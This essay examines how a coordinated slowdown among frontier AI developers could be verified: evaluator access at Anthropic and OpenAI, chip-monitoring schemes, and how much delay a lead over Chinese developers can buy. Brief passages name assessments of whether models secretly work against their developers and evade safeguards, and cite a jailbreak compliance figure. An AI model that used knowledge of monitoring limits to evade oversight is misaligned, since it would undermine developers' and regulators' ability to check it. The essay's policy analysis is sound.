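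Larger training runs also do not explain Anthropic's recent speed. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the nonprofit's staff spent eleven weeks inside the company. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. An agreement that capped only compute growth would have missed this acceleration.

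Outsiders could easily have missed it too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its research. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above two.

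Even an inspector with all the data would struggle to enforce a limit on the speed of progress. METR's main measurement suggests that progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. If the agreed limit were 1.5 times the old rate, a company measured at 1.9 could still plausibly claim to have complied. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed over a similar threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

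A limit on computing power for research would be easier to check. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers who work faster with AI also need more chips to test their ideas, so restricting those chips would slow them down. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

In that model, a company that halved its research computing would lose about 27% of its speed, because 0.5^0.45 is about 0.73. A 76% increase in effective labour would make up the loss, and better AI agents could supply it. To halve its speed by restricting chips alone, the company would have to give up nearly four-fifths of its research computing, and the limit would have to tighten as the agents improved.

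### The evaluators' terms of access

Most of this evidence is inside the company, so a rival would need someone it trusted there. Anthropic has gone furthest in allowing this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in them.

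Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists details of computing and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. Checking a developer's pace would depend on those details.

METR's study of Anthropic's speed, which began before the company announced this arrangement, shows what such access can achieve. METR held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on training compute, headcount and unreleased models. It could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny adds that partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. An inspector enforcing a limit on research computing would need very similar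 figures.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. The four organisations named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* each have a separate task.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Six weeks, starting in early December |
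| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI told NPR that no standards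 for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

The rules on what evaluators may publish are also mixed. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but not to cut a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo Research considers its right to explain such limits publicly essential (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

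### Would they notice a broken promise?

METR would have a fair chance of verifying an agreement at Anthropic. It has seen internal data on training, and a large secret run would be hard to hide from people who use the company's own tools every day. METR could more easily miss a breach of the 14-day wait, because it would have to know which of many internal jobs counted as capabilities research.

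OpenAI's assessors are much less likely to notice a breach. OpenAI has asked them to study alignment and monitoring, and none has the job of checking OpenAI's pace. METR could examine its assigned training run thoroughly without learning that another had started. Transluce might come across a secret new model. It could not publish its results on that model, but its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

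If METR reported that Anthropic had kept its promise, OpenAI would still have to take METR's word for it, because the details that would prove it could also help OpenAI catch up. A single evaluator working inside both companies could address this by telling each only whether the other had complied. During the pandemic, trade associations similarly shared drug makers' total capacity but not each company's figures.

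METR is an obvious candidate for that role. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. They did so before the summer's incidents, so fear of a repeat cannot have been the reason.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The last point is the hardest to answer. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions, whereas the nuclear industry's inspectors had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant. METR has shown more independence than Gyges feared. It took no payment from Anthropic for the study of its speed, disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company, and told readers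 how much evidence was missing.

Embedded evaluators are still a large improvement on tests of finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

### Monitoring the chips

Hardware could make verification less dependent on a company's goodwill. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of its training data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would take snapshots from a sample of chips and rerun small parts of the training to check whether the snapshots could have come from the recorded training. They would also track chip sales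 so that nobody could build up a large hidden supply.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check on large-scale AI work, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. Governments could use several at once in case one failed, but engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of these technologies.

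Reinforcement learning makes training harder to detect by monitoring chips. The model spends much of its time generating answers, so the chips' activity can look a lot like ordinary use by customers. Chip monitoring also can't reveal that a researcher has found a way to get twice as much from the same computing power. It is therefore best suited to catching a huge forbidden training run, and much less useful for measuring how fast a company is progressing.

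### How far behind are the outsiders?

Even perfect verification would cover only the developers that had signed the agreement. The most important outsiders are Chinese companies. They also make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

In April 2026 Kyle Chan told a House committee that China's top models were "several months or more" behind America's. A month later Anthropic's *2028* (2026) put the gap at "at least several months". By the end of November, Amodei was estimating that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Comparisons of released models may understate the lead, since American developers have much stronger ones that they haven't released.

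Chips are the main constraint on Chinese developers. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate in June that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's total output in 2026 will provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Even so, Chinese developers are less than a year behind, which Anthropic attributes to their talent, loopholes in the export controls and copying from American models.

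The US government has begun to close one of the loopholes. Since 19 November, overseas data centres have needed licences for advanced chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to computing power from overseas data centres.

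Anthropic thinks that tighter controls and an end to copying might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company would profit from both, so its estimate is probably optimistic.

### How much delay can a lead buy?

Amodei claims that developers could slow down together without giving up "the United States' lead in AI". The usual objection is that any slowing lets less careful developers catch up. Anthropic's own paper gives some evidence for this worry, reporting that only 3 of the 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. US government testers found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

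If outsiders progress at the leaders' normal speed, the leaders can delay their own work by no more than the length of their lead before outsiders catch up. Suppose the lead is G months. If the leaders stop completely, outsiders draw level after G months. If the leaders work at half speed, it takes 2G months. In both cases, the leaders end up G months behind where they would otherwise have been, so slowing gently spreads the delay over a longer period without increasing it.

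Developers with a six-month lead can gain at most six months. A 12-month lead would let them gain a year, the low end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted, but they would have no lead left.

Copying lengthens the possible delay, because outsiders who learn from the leaders' released models slow down when the leaders do. Let c be the share of the outsiders' progress that comes from copying, and s the leaders' speed as a fraction of normal. The outsiders then move at 1 − c + cs times their normal speed. Each month, they gain (1 − c)(1 − s) months on the leaders, who give up 1 − s months of progress. By the time the outsiders catch up, the total delay is G/(1 − c).

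| Share of outsiders' progress that comes from copying | 6-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| Three quarters | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

If the leaders insist on keeping half their lead, every figure in the table halves. Nobody knows the true share, and it would probably shrink as the outsiders got closer and had less to copy.

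The leaders could also stop releasing new models, which would leave outsiders with nothing new to copy. If half of the outsiders' progress came from copying, they would slow to half speed, and leaders working at half speed could keep their lead indefinitely. But every leading developer would have to stop releasing models, because outsiders can copy whichever strong model is on sale. Anthropic's release pause therefore does little to slow outsiders while OpenAI and Google keep selling their models.

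Recent acceleration gives Amodei's claim more support. If the leaders have doubled their speed and outsiders have not, the leaders could return to their old pace without outsiders gaining on them. It is unclear whether outsiders have sped up too. When METR included models from all developers, it estimated a rate 1.4 times the earlier one, but it thought quirks in the benchmark data might explain the difference from Anthropic's 1.9.

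The margin is much smaller if a leading American company stays out, since the leading American companies are only a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead would lose half of it by stopping all work for six weeks. Anthropic's delay affects only pretraining and will probably set the company back far less than that.

The objection about less careful developers is also partly wrong, because slowing the leaders does not speed up the outsiders. A company that relies on its own research will reach a dangerous capability on the same date whatever the leaders do, and one that copies them will reach it later if they slow down.

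Leaders that slow down lose time at the front, which they could use to prepare defences. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A leader that slows down would have such tools later, and less time to use them before a careless rival caught up. Anthropic also warns that a neck-and-neck race with China would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures. A slowdown that used up the whole lead could result in such a race.

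### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

An agreement that included China would ease this limit. In November Amodei again urged the United States to seek coordination with China on safety, while "holding the line on export controls". The two governments have taken only small steps so far.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. These are the firmest commitments the two governments have made, but they cover only talking and sharing information.

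The results of the November talks in Shenzhen are vaguer. Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

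None of these commitments or remarks limits how fast a company in either country may improve its models. The incident channel could still help American developers indirectly. If Chinese officials received through it a prompt and honest account of an accident like OpenAI's, they might press their own companies to take precautions, and American developers would then be a little less afraid of being the only ones to slow down.

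A real limit would require inspectors in both Chinese and American companies, or monitoring devices on both countries' chips. China has little reason to accept either from the United States, which is restricting China's supply of chips, unless it gets something valuable in return. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares other discoveries with the laggard in exchange for its restraint.
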